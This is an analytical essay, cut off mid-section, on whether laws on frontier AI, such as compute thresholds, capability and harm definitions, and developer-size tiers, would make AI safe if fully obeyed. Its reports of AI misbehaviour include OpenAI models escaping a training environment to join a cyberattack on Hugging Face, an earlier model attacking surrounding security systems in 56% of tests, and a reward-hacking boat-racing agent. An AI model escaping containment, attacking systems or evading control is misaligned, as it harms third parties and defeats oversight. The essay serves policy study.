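# Whether a legal rule on AI development could make advanced AI safe if fully followed

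## What would it mean for a rule to make AI safe if followed?

Laws on advanced AI place duties on the companies that build the most capable models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research guided by more than 100 experts, found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary and that only a small number of jurisdictions had begun to make parts of it compulsory. Public debate about these laws is mostly about whether legislatures can pass them and whether companies will get away with breaking them. Less attention goes to whether advanced AI would be safe if every developer fully complied.

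Whether a rule would make AI safe if followed is a separate question from whether it can be passed, enforced or applied abroad. Passing it depends on voters and lobbying. Enforcing it depends on inspectors, penalties and how easily a company can hide what it does. Binding developers abroad depends on treaties and trade. A rule could succeed in all three respects and still protect nobody because it requires the wrong thing.

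People easily confuse the question of what a rule should say with the question of whether it could pass. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, the forum writer TsviBT reports asking between five and ten people, some of them knowledgeable about policy, what a law against artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full breadth of human ability) might look like. All replied that they had not thought about it. TsviBT guessed that they saw little point in the question while such a ban had no political support. The sample is tiny, but the answers fit a wider habit of putting off work on what a rule should say until it looks likely to pass.

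Full compliance with a rule means compliance with its text. A company that dislikes a rule can obey every word and still defeat its purpose. *The problem with defining an AGI ban by outcome*, an essay by a lawyer, compares this to multinationals legally avoiding tax. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls such a mismatch between text and purpose "governance misspecification". If the text allows this, the fault lies in the rule, and stricter enforcement won't fix it.

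### Where a rule can take hold

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Unlike older systems, which each did one job, general-purpose models write, program, answer questions and operate computers. Developers make them in stages, and a law can apply to any stage.

The first stage is initial training. A program goes through an enormous amount of text and other data, repeatedly trying to predict what comes next. After each mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of billions of connections. Engineers don't write the rules by which the finished model works, so they can't simply look them up. The work requires specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A project of that size is hard to overlook, and a law can require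 a licence before it starts or cap the computing power it uses.

Developers then train the raw model further, teaching it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and work through a problem in steps before answering. Improvements in ability have increasingly come from this later training and from giving the model more computing power each time someone uses it. A rule tied only to the size of the first training run therefore misses a growing part of what makes a model capable.

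During or after training, the company measures what the model can do and tries to provoke harmful behaviour. A law can require these tests and specify what must happen after a bad result.

A company's staff may use a model before its release, for instance to write software. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment during an exercise and joined a large group of other AI agents in a cyberattack on the technology firm Hugging Face. The attack went on for days before Hugging Face raised the alarm. A duty that applies only when a company puts a model on the market would not cover such an exercise.

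Release comes last. A company can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, which lets it watch for abuse and cut off customers. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download, but it can't recall them afterward. A law can forbid a release, set conditions on it or require reports when something goes wrong.

### What a law can order

Many countries require dairies to pasteurise milk, commonly by heating it to about 72 °C for 15 seconds. Scientists had already discovered that heat kills the dangerous bacteria, so the law only had to make a working method compulsory. No such method exists for advanced AI where it is most needed.

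That point is alignment, the property that an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Developers can train a model to behave well in the situations they think of, but nobody knows how to reliably ensure that a very capable system has the intended goals and keeps to them in situations nobody tried. Common Dreams reported that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Superintelligence here means AI far beyond humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Andrea Miotti, in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, also sees no technical solution in sight. Miotti is arguing for a ban and has reason to stress the gap, but Hubinger's admission is harder to discount because his employer builds these systems.

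A legislature cannot close a gap like this just by ordering it closed. It can usefully order a set of procedures today, and experts broadly agree on what these should include. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) reports on a survey sent to 92 experts from laboratories, universities and civil society, with 50 statements about what laboratories should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that laboratories should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, admit outside auditors, restrict how people use their models and have testers attack them (known as red teaming). On average, the respondents agreed with all 50 statements. However, a survey of opinion cannot establish whether doing all of these things would be enough to make AI safe, and the same paper acknowledges that best practices had "not yet emerged".

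Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that complying with procedural regulation, such as periodic reports and transparency duties, would not be enough to make AI safe. They distinguish such procedures from the scientific evaluation that shows a product to be safe in use. A company could follow every procedure and still lack that evaluation, they argue, because no theory connects a model's results on a test to its behaviour on inputs outside the test. Their argument rules out a guarantee of safety, but audits and tests may still find problems.

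Solving alignment would make the law much easier to write, because it could simply require the safe method. The law would still be needed because, as *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* points out, careless or hostile groups could run a superintelligence without that method, and someone would have to stop them.

### Two rules that look sufficient

A rule that forbids developers from causing a catastrophe would be sufficient by its own wording, because if every developer obeyed it, none would cause one. But developers couldn't tell in advance whether they were obeying it. To know whether starting a training run is legal, an engineer would have to predict what the finished model will do, in whose hands, over several years. Nobody can predict that, so she could comply only by luck.

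*The problem with defining an AGI ban by outcome* adds the objection that a law defining the forbidden thing by its catastrophic result cannot take effect until the damage is done, and no court would be left after an extinction. Ordinary criminal law also judges after the event. A court decides whether a killing was murder or manslaughter once the victim is dead, and when it decides wrongly, society absorbs the error. Still, the threat of punishment makes people careful in advance, and a duty stated as a result leaves the choice of means to the people who know the technology best. That works well where careful people know which acts are dangerous. A softer outcome standard, such as "keep the risk of catastrophe low", has the same advantages and much of the same difficulty.

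The other short rule is to build no advanced AI. Engineers can follow it simply by not building such systems, but we would lose whatever benefits advanced AI would have brought. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, argues that a system able to help design a deadly virus might also help develop vaccines quickly, perhaps even a universal vaccine, and that a ban on such systems gives up both capabilities. The reply also treats the danger of a machine takeover as fanciful, which is a much more contested claim, but the point about vaccines does not depend on it.

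The word "advanced" also needs a definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition even of "frontier AI". One common definition covers any model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. Under that definition, last year's system drops out of the category when someone releases a better one, even though its abilities and any danger they pose haven't changed. The lawyer's essay recommends following the example of nuclear agreements, which rely on measurable precursors such as eight kilograms of plutonium, and treats the task of finding equivalents for AI as unfinished.

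### Five tests

The failures of these two rules suggest five questions to ask about any other rule. The list is a working tool for this purpose and does not come from any statute or standard.

1. Is the rule sufficient? If everyone it binds obeys, does the harm it aims at fail to occur, or stay below a stated level of risk?
2. Is it followable? Can developers tell, before they act, what they must do to comply?
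3. Is it checkable? Can an outsider establish compliance from evidence that is actually obtainable?
4. Does it still permit useful development?
5. Does it last as the technology changes?

A rule that developers can follow may still be hard for others to check. If a rule banned AI systems from writing their successors' code, engineers would know whether they were obeying it, but an inspector looking at the finished code would struggle to tell who or what had written it. A duty to publish a safety plan is easy to follow and to check, but may achieve very little. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) collects doubts about whether the European Union's AI Act can be followed and whether compliance can be checked. Critics say that compliance depends on unsolved problems in explainability, human oversight and cybersecurity, and that nobody can properly measure it without agreed benchmarks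 for notions such as bias. Measurement is likely to be harder for catastrophic risks, because catastrophes are much rarer than cases of bias.

To keep AI safe, a rule would have to keep working as the technology changes. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* contains a fictional scene in which a safety engineer worries about unexplored capabilities in her company's new model. Her manager answers that her job is to get the model past the official standards. She protests that Congress adopted those standards before a recent technical invention and that everyone knows they are out of date. The scene is not evidence, but it describes full compliance with outdated standards, and the shift of progress from initial to later training is a real technical change similar to the invention in the story.

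A rule that does well on one test often does badly on another. Narrow wording with a number in it helps both the developer and the inspector, but the number is usually the first part to go out of date. Broad wording lasts longer but leaves everyone unsure what the rule requires.

### What counts as safe

Whether following a rule is enough to make AI safe depends on the harm in question, and people who ask for safe AI have different harms in mind.

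Some people call AI safe if humans stay in control of it. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Using evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Others call AI safe if nobody uses it to kill large numbers of people, for example with a biological weapon. In that case, a person does the harm with the model's help. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

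A rule can address one of these harms and leave the other untouched. If someone solved alignment and the law made the solution compulsory, the system would do what its user intends, even if the user intends to cause an epidemic. Strict checks on customers may keep terrorists away from a model, but they do nothing about a model that pursues its own goals inside the company that built it.

"Safe" can also mean that the remaining risk stays below a stated level. Most laws in this field address catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or damage above about a billion dollars, though each has its own definition. Such a rule needs a numerical limit and a way to estimate whether a model meets it. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the world's risk management frameworks "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks".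 Current estimates of the risk are personal judgments. Hubinger, for example, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. A regulator who wanted to limit that chance to one in a million would need a calculation that other people could repeat, and no one has such a calculation.

Whether a rule would make AI safe depends heavily on how much risk counts as safe. Only the rule against building anything comes close to reducing the risk to zero, but almost any sensible rule would make it lower than it would otherwise be.

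### From review boards to draft statutes

Early proposals to regulate AGI gave little detail about what the rules would require. In 2004 the American judge Richard Posner suggested a federal board that would review research in dangerous fields and forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival. The legal scholar Grant Wilson later proposed a treaty that would require states to regulate a technology if experts decided it gave rise to a "reasonable level of concern". In 2012 Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed review boards for AGI research, modelled on the ones that oversee medical and social research at universities. *Regulation and AI Risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, describes several early advocates of regulation as "vague on the details".

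Vague words like "undue" and "reasonable" would have left a board for AGI to decide which designs were dangerous, and nobody could have told its members how. A university review board, by contrast, has standards to apply, such as the informed consent of the people in a study.

Critics at the time mostly focused on the enforcement and reach of rules rather than their content. John McGinnis (2010) feared an arms race between nations, and Kaushal and Nolan (2015) warned that any project willing to skirt the rules would gain a head start. Matthew Scherer (2015) thought regulation was feasible because governments and large corporations were taking over more of the research. McGinnis did address content indirectly by proposing that the government fund research into safe AGI, which might produce a method that a law could later require.

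*Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023), a review of the field, found more organised literature on the nature of the problem than on drafting concrete proposals. Demand for rules has grown since, and The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) describes many people as wanting more oversight and stricter guardrails. There are now actual texts to examine, all of which have to specify which systems they cover, and most of which rely on tests of some kind. Some require disclosure, in particular of a safety framework, a developer's published plan for testing its models and responding to given levels of risk. Others set a required result and let the developer choose how to achieve it. More demanding proposals would have the developer prove safety in advance, or build systems that themselves obey the law. Campaigners want a ban on superintelligence. Other rules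 apply after development, such as those on who may use a finished model and for what.

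## Can a statute say which AI systems are dangerous?

A law on dangerous AI has to specify which systems it covers. Legislators want to cover the dangerous systems and no others, but nobody can tell how dangerous a model is by inspecting it. They therefore use a measurable proxy, such as the amount of computation used in training. If a dangerous system falls outside the proxy, the law does not cover it, even if every developer obeys.

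The Institute for Law & AI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* analyses this failure with three terms from technical AI safety. The ideal specification of an AI system is what its designers want it to do. The design specification is the goal they build in, and the revealed specification is the goal that best describes how the finished system behaves. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it for scoring points, which was easier to implement. The program never finished the course, because it scored more by driving in tight circles and collecting the same power-ups repeatedly, even though it crashed into other boats and occasionally caught fire.

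A law's ideal specification is its purpose. Its design specification is its text, including the proxies it uses. Its revealed specification is the effect it has once courts and agencies have interpreted and enforced it. A law is misspecified when that effect fails to serve its purpose.

A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is meant to make people drive safely. It is overinclusive because it forbids some safe driving, such as 60 on an empty road in good weather, and underinclusive because it permits some dangerous driving, such as 50 in thick fog. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer pointed out that the limit is still much easier to follow and enforce than an order to "drive safely". An imperfect proxy can therefore be worth having. Each error in a speed limit is small, but a law on catastrophic risk has less room for error because a single missed system could cause the harm.

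A state can comply with an arms control rule and still defeat its purpose. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed "not to place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down on their target before completing a full circle. These missiles could evade the American early warning system, but they were legal because an object that hasn't completed a full circle is not "in orbit". The two countries didn't agree on better wording until 1979.

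*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends using fewer proxies, writing the law's purpose into its text, regularly reviewing whether the rule still works, and updating it quickly. It acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses help, and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. Agencies can update rules quickly when they care enough. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and Nvidia modified its chips to comply and kept selling them there. A year later the department banned the modified chips too, and put the new rule into effect in less than a week.

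### Training compute

Most laws on frontier AI set their threshold by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers plan this number before training, so they can tell whether the law will apply to them. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small firms.

In 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high thresholds in later American bills to this order. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point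 operations". A foundation model here means one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. The New York State Assembly (2026) used the same definition in its revision of the state's RAISE Act, as did the Illinois General Assembly in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, would apply nearly the same wording nationwide.

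The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. A developer can contest this, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

Engineers commonly estimate the compute for a training run with a short formula:

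C = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. Processing each token takes two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. For models that use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, only those weights count.

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^12 active parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the American threshold. With 1.7 × 10^13 tokens, it gives 1.02 × 10^26, just over the threshold. The second model was trained on about 13% more text, and no one could say that this makes it more dangerous. Any numerical limit produces pairs like this, which is a problem because a developer can choose which of the two to build.

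The formula covers only the initial training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, report that later training used to take about 1% of the total compute and that industry observers now put it at 10% to 20%. If the smaller model's 9 × 10^25 operations were only 80% of its total, the total would be about 1.13 × 10^26, and the model would be over the line after all. It therefore matters what each law counts:

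- California, New York and Illinois count the original training run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer.
- The FRONTIER Act does the same but replaces "material" with "substantial".
- The EU's AI Act mentions initial training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, meaning training material that another model writes.
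- California's earlier Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate line for fine-tuning. According to a California State Assembly analysis of one version, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model.

Even so, it is not always clear which computation counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computation for synthetic data, which the American definitions don't mention. Training runs often crash and restart from a saved copy, and it is unclear whether the repeated part counts twice. It is also unclear whether to count experimental techniques that use a lot of computation but improve nothing. If future models keep learning while people use them, all use might count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators could answer each of these questions, but that states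 would answer them differently, so a model might count as frontier in one state and not in another.

The California text also has a gap when two companies train the same model in turn. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and a second trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to reach the frontier threshold, and neither company has done so. On a natural reading, the model has no frontier developer, so no one owes the duties.

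### How a compute line ages

Developers keep finding methods that produce the same ability with less computation. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take a ninth of that in two years, or about 1.1 × 10^25. That is barely above the European threshold and far below the American one. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, the figure after two years is about 2.8 × 10^24, which is below both.

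*The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that the cost of training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021, a factor of 200. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, as the article estimates, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of four and better methods for the remaining factor of 50, or about 2.7 a year. This is a rough calculation about a simple image model, so it is weak evidence about today's systems, but it suggests that a threefold improvement each year would not be unusual.

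Meanwhile, cheaper hardware and larger budgets are bringing more models above the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's briefing, counts only a handful of models above 10^26 today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Many of those will be ordinary products. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more harmless models while missing dangerous abilities that become possible below it.

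The United States had this problem with supercomputers. In 1991 it restricted exports of any computer capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As foreign manufacturers caught up, the government raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999. It raised the limit three more times in 2000, to 85,000 million. By the late 1990s, anyone could link ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so the limit did little to restrict access to computing power, but the government kept this type of limit until 2006.

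To keep the FRONTIER Act's thresholds up to date, a senior Commerce Department official would review them at least every two years, taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. However, the official could only raise them. That could exempt harmless models, but it wouldn't help if better methods made smaller models dangerous, because the thresholds would then need to be lowered. In California, any change is up to the legislature. According to a California Legislature analysis of Senate Bill 53, the state's Department of Technology must advise on the law's scope from 2027.

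A statute can also lower its compute threshold automatically. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggest using a formula that lowers it as new models do better on standard benchmarks, much as American law adjusts some dollar amounts for inflation. This would keep the threshold close to a fixed level of ability, but the rule would cover more and more harmless models and small developers. They estimated that 10^26 operations would cost around $100 million or more. At those prices, 2.8 × 10^24 operations cost about $3 million, which many start-ups and some universities can afford.

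Some legislators have used the cost of training to define which models a law covers. Senate Bill 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computation cost over $100 million. Once hardware became cheap enough, a new model trained in exactly the same way would fall outside the bill, although it would be no safer. An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, avoids this by covering models that meet either condition.

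### Abilities that training compute misses

A developer can also give a small model much of a large model's ability at lower cost by training it on the large model's answers, a method called distillation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original version of the RAISE Act, covered any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, a twentieth of the $100 million threshold for other models. The revised version, which takes effect in January 2027, has no such clause. It counts later training of an existing model, but a distilled model is usually a new one, and the definition does not clearly add the large model's training to the distilled model's total.

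Even the original clause might not have covered every way of using a large model to train a small one. It defined distillation as a "supervised learning technique", in which a model learns to imitate examples. A developer can also use reinforcement learning, by having the large model grade the small model's attempts and rewarding the good ones.

Computation at run time is harder to deal with. In September 2024, shortly before the veto of Senate Bill 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. It improved on earlier models in mathematics and programming largely through reinforcement learning and longer thinking, whereas many people had expected the company's next advance to be a model with far more training compute. The small version, o1-mini, also outperformed many frontier models in both fields, and Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it almost certain that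 the bill would not have covered o1-mini. Other companies soon copied the approach.

Run-time computation happens after training, and the customer often decides how much to buy. The same weights can perform modestly for one user and much better for another who pays for more computation. A customer can also run many copies together. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than a single large one just because each took less computation to train. Clusters of cheap machines defeated the limit on supercomputers in much the same way.

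A law could add run-time computation to the total, but the developer would then have to know in advance how heavily others will use the model. It could also require developers to test a model with plenty of run-time computation. The original RAISE Act did this by requiring developers to consider whether someone could run the model "with increased computational resources" in a way that increased the risk. The duty was sensible, but it applied only to models already above the training threshold.

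### Dangerous capabilities

A law could instead name the abilities that make a model dangerous. Anderljung and 23 colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, define frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to put the public at severe risk. The examples they give are helping a non-expert make new biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive personalised disinformation, attacking computer systems on an unprecedented scale, and evading human control through deception.

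The paper's definition uses "could" because many of the proposed precautions have to begin before anyone knows what the model can do. But the word makes the definition hard to apply. A developer planning a training run would have to decide whether the resulting model might be dangerous, and the paper concedes that "there is no rigorous method for reliably determining" this in advance. It calls the definition too imprecise for a regulation, and an appendix discusses alternatives without endorsing any.

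Alternatively, an expert regulator could keep a list of dangerous capabilities and revise it over time. The list could improve with experience, but revisions might not keep up with the technology, or the list might grow until it burdens harmless work. The regulator would also need a way to tell which planned models are likely to acquire a listed capability. The legislature could restrain the regulator by requiring it to consider the likely scale and probability of harm, though according to the paper, such estimates would be "exceedingly difficult and contentious".

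Another option is to regulate only models expected to perform better than one that testers have shown to lack dangerous capabilities, since any model expected to perform worse is presumably safe too. The law's scope would narrow as testers learned more. But the regulator would have to predict which new models will perform better, and a model trained with less computation and data than an older one may still surpass it because of a better algorithm. To tell important differences between models from trivial ones, the regulator would need the company's most sensitive technical information and the skill to interpret it.

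A law could also wait until tests show that a model has a dangerous capability and apply only then. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would reward companies for not looking, because a company whose careless tests miss the capability would stay exempt. A separate duty to test could remove much of this incentive, but the legislature would then need some other way to decide who has to test. The law would also apply late, because dangerous properties may appear during training, and by the time anyone has confirmed them, the company already has a model that its staff can use or someone can steal.

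Definitions based on broad ability can miss dangerous specialised systems. Anderljung and colleagues mention researchers who set a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules and got more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. They deliberately exclude such narrow systems from their definition and recommend separate rules for them. Executive Order 14110 partly did this by setting a lower threshold for biological models. The newer state laws have no such threshold and cover only foundation models with broad training data, so a powerful tool for designing pathogens could fall outside them.

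### The size of the harm

American texts also contain figures for deaths and damage. In California's law, catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The current New York and Illinois texts use the same figures. The original RAISE Act and the Illinois bill that offers a choice between compute and cost both set the minimum at 100 people.

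Whether a statute sets its threshold at 50 or 100 deaths makes little practical difference, because nobody can predict the toll of a future incident that precisely. A terrorist who can kill 50 people with a new pathogen can probably kill many more.

Training compute determines which systems the law covers, while these figures define the risks the developer must address. In California's text, harm counts as catastrophic only if it involves a frontier model. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations helped someone build a biological weapon, the resulting deaths would fall outside the definition, however many there were.

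The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up over several incidents. If a model carried out 40 separate cyberattacks that each did $100 million of damage, the total would be $4 billion, but no attack would reach the threshold. A legislature could fix this by adding related incidents together, though it would then have to define "related".

A law that selected systems by the size of the harm they might cause would have the same problem as a rule against causing a catastrophe, because developers would have to foresee the harm to know whether the law applied to them. Harm figures are more useful for deciding when a government may intervene. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, summarizes a draft that Anthropic sent to members of Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that poses a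 foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The judge would have evidence about a particular model, which a developer doesn't have before training begins, but the government would still have to show what the model is likely to do.

### The size of the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this to American financial regulation, where many duties depend on the size of the institution because its products change too quickly to regulate one by one.

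Spending is easier for a legislature to follow than training methods, and a company that spends $1 billion on AI knows it. A rule based on a company's spending also covers risks that don't belong to any one model, which a rule about individual models could overlook. A company may fail to protect an algorithm that would let a foreign power build its own dangerous systems, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety equipment. Two models may be dangerous only together, for instance if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other, much weaker, has learned unpublished details about making biological weapons.

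The sample text still has to define which AI research counts, and it refers to models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". Two accountants might disagree about which projects that includes, but their disagreement would rarely matter for a company that does little besides such research.

Recent laws and bills combine company size with training compute. California, New York and Illinois put extra duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The online post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a loophole in an earlier federal draft that also relied on revenue. A well-funded laboratory with no products to sell could train frontier models without any duties under that draft. California's gap is smaller because such a laboratory still has some duties, but it would not have to publish a safety framework.

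The FRONTIER Act has three tiers. Its basic duties apply to anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold, regardless of revenue, and the post calls this a welcome fix. A large developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past 36 months. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion, which about five companies would meet, according to the post. The fix is only partial because the upper tiers require both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spent $10 billion and earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier. Anthropic's framework closes this gap by covering developers of very large models if either their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion.

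Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a threshold for companies will need fewer changes than one for models, since the firms at the frontier change more slowly than their products. They are probably right if the aim is to keep track of the leading companies, but a company threshold could still miss systems that reach a fixed level of danger. If the cost of producing a given ability falls threefold a year, work that costs $1 billion today will cost about $110 million in two years, well within reach of companies below the threshold. The California Legislature acknowledged this, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

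### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds see them as a way to decide which models need a closer look, not as the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Most supporters of Senate Bill 1047 described its figure of 10^26 operations as a rough proxy for the next generation of models. Anderljung and colleagues likewise suggest a compute threshold as a simple, objective starting point, since models trained with more compute tend to have broader and deeper abilities. The European presumption is consistent with this view because the developer can rebut it.

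This answers much of the criticism about overinclusion. If the law only requires an examination for models above the line, the developer of a harmless model spends some time and money and then faces no further requirements. The defence is much weaker for models below the line, because nobody examines them. A first filter should therefore set a low line and lead to a check that takes little time or money. The American laws set a high line instead, which makes sense for laws that aim to spare smaller companies but makes it more likely that dangerous models go unexamined.

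Better drafting could fix many of the faults. A legislature could state how to count synthetic data and repeated runs, and add together the computation used by successive developers so that someone is always responsible. It could restore New York's clause on distillation and set a separate threshold for biological models. It could let the regulator lower thresholds as well as raise them, and cover developers that spend heavily even if they have no revenue. A power to designate individual models below the threshold, as in the EU, would help with exceptions. Most of these clauses have precedents in the texts above, and none requires a scientific discovery.

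Even a perfectly drafted law would have other faults. A regulator who can lower the threshold has to know how far to lower it, which depends on how quickly the computation needed for dangerous abilities is falling. The power to designate small models is useful only if someone can recognise the dangerous ones, preferably before a company publishes their weights. No one can yet calculate from a training plan what the finished model will be able to do, or what it might do with more run-time computation or in combination with other systems. A purpose clause can help a judge interpret an ambiguous word, but it doesn't help anyone predict a model's abilities.

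A legislature can get around some of this ignorance by setting a very low threshold and examining nearly every model, provided the examination can tell dangerous models from harmless ones. The difficulty would then be the number of developers. Anderljung and colleagues assume that highly capable models will still require large resources. They note that if millions of people could build such models, regulators might have to put more effort into controlling how people use AI and protecting society against dangerous uses.

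## Can tests show that a model meets a safety rule?

A regulator who examines nearly every model needs tests that distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. Testers can often show convincingly that a model is dangerous, but showing that it is safe is much harder, and for some dangers nobody knows how to do it.

### What a test result proves

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do tasks that resemble steps towards serious harm, such as breaking into a practice computer network or finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. If the model succeeds and other testers can reproduce the result, it has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have worded the task badly, given the model too little time or the wrong tools, or tested a version that refuses such requests. The best result anyone has obtained is therefore a lower bound on what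 the model can do.

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra relied on successes of this kind. The company's safety framework sets a "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out new attacks on such targets given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra had reached it. The model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. It had also scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built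 a new test from 20 recent ones, and during that test the model found and exploited two more that were previously unknown.

This is strong evidence, but it came after OpenAI had built Astra and begun using it internally. That would have been too late to follow a rule against training any model with Critical cyber abilities. Tests during training can give an earlier warning, and some training of Astra was still under way that summer, but a test can only detect an ability that the partly trained model already has.

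A law can instead use test results to decide which precautions a developer must take. As soon as OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, it paused internal work with Astra that lacked stricter security. A statute could require such precautions whenever tests cannot rule out a specified level of danger. But testers can rarely rule anything out, so the precautions might soon apply to most capable models, including harmless ones.

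Bengio and colleagues reported that several developers were in this position over biological weapons in 2025. Exam questions test what a model knows, but the danger depends on how much the model helps a novice. Researchers can measure this in an uplift trial. They randomly assign novices to use either a model or ordinary internet searches, then compare how many in each group complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks.

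Suppose a trial has two groups of 75 people, one with the model and one without, and four people in each group succeed, or about 5%. The true success rate with the model could still be more than double the rate without it, because with so few successes the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about seven percentage points in either direction. A larger trial would narrow the interval, but it would cost more, and developers would probably release better models before it ended.

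### What a model tends to do

A model that can cause harm may never do so unless someone asks. Testers therefore also measure propensity, meaning what a model tends to do when nobody is steering it towards harm. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests when it ran without its production safeguards, while Astra never did.

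Testers push a model as hard as they can to find out what it can do, but they have to leave it alone in a realistic setting to find out what it tends to do, because any pushing changes how it behaves. Astra could do serious damage, so a claim that it is safe has to rest on its safeguards and on clean results like the one above. The strength of a clean result as evidence depends partly on the number of trials.

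### How many clean trials are enough?

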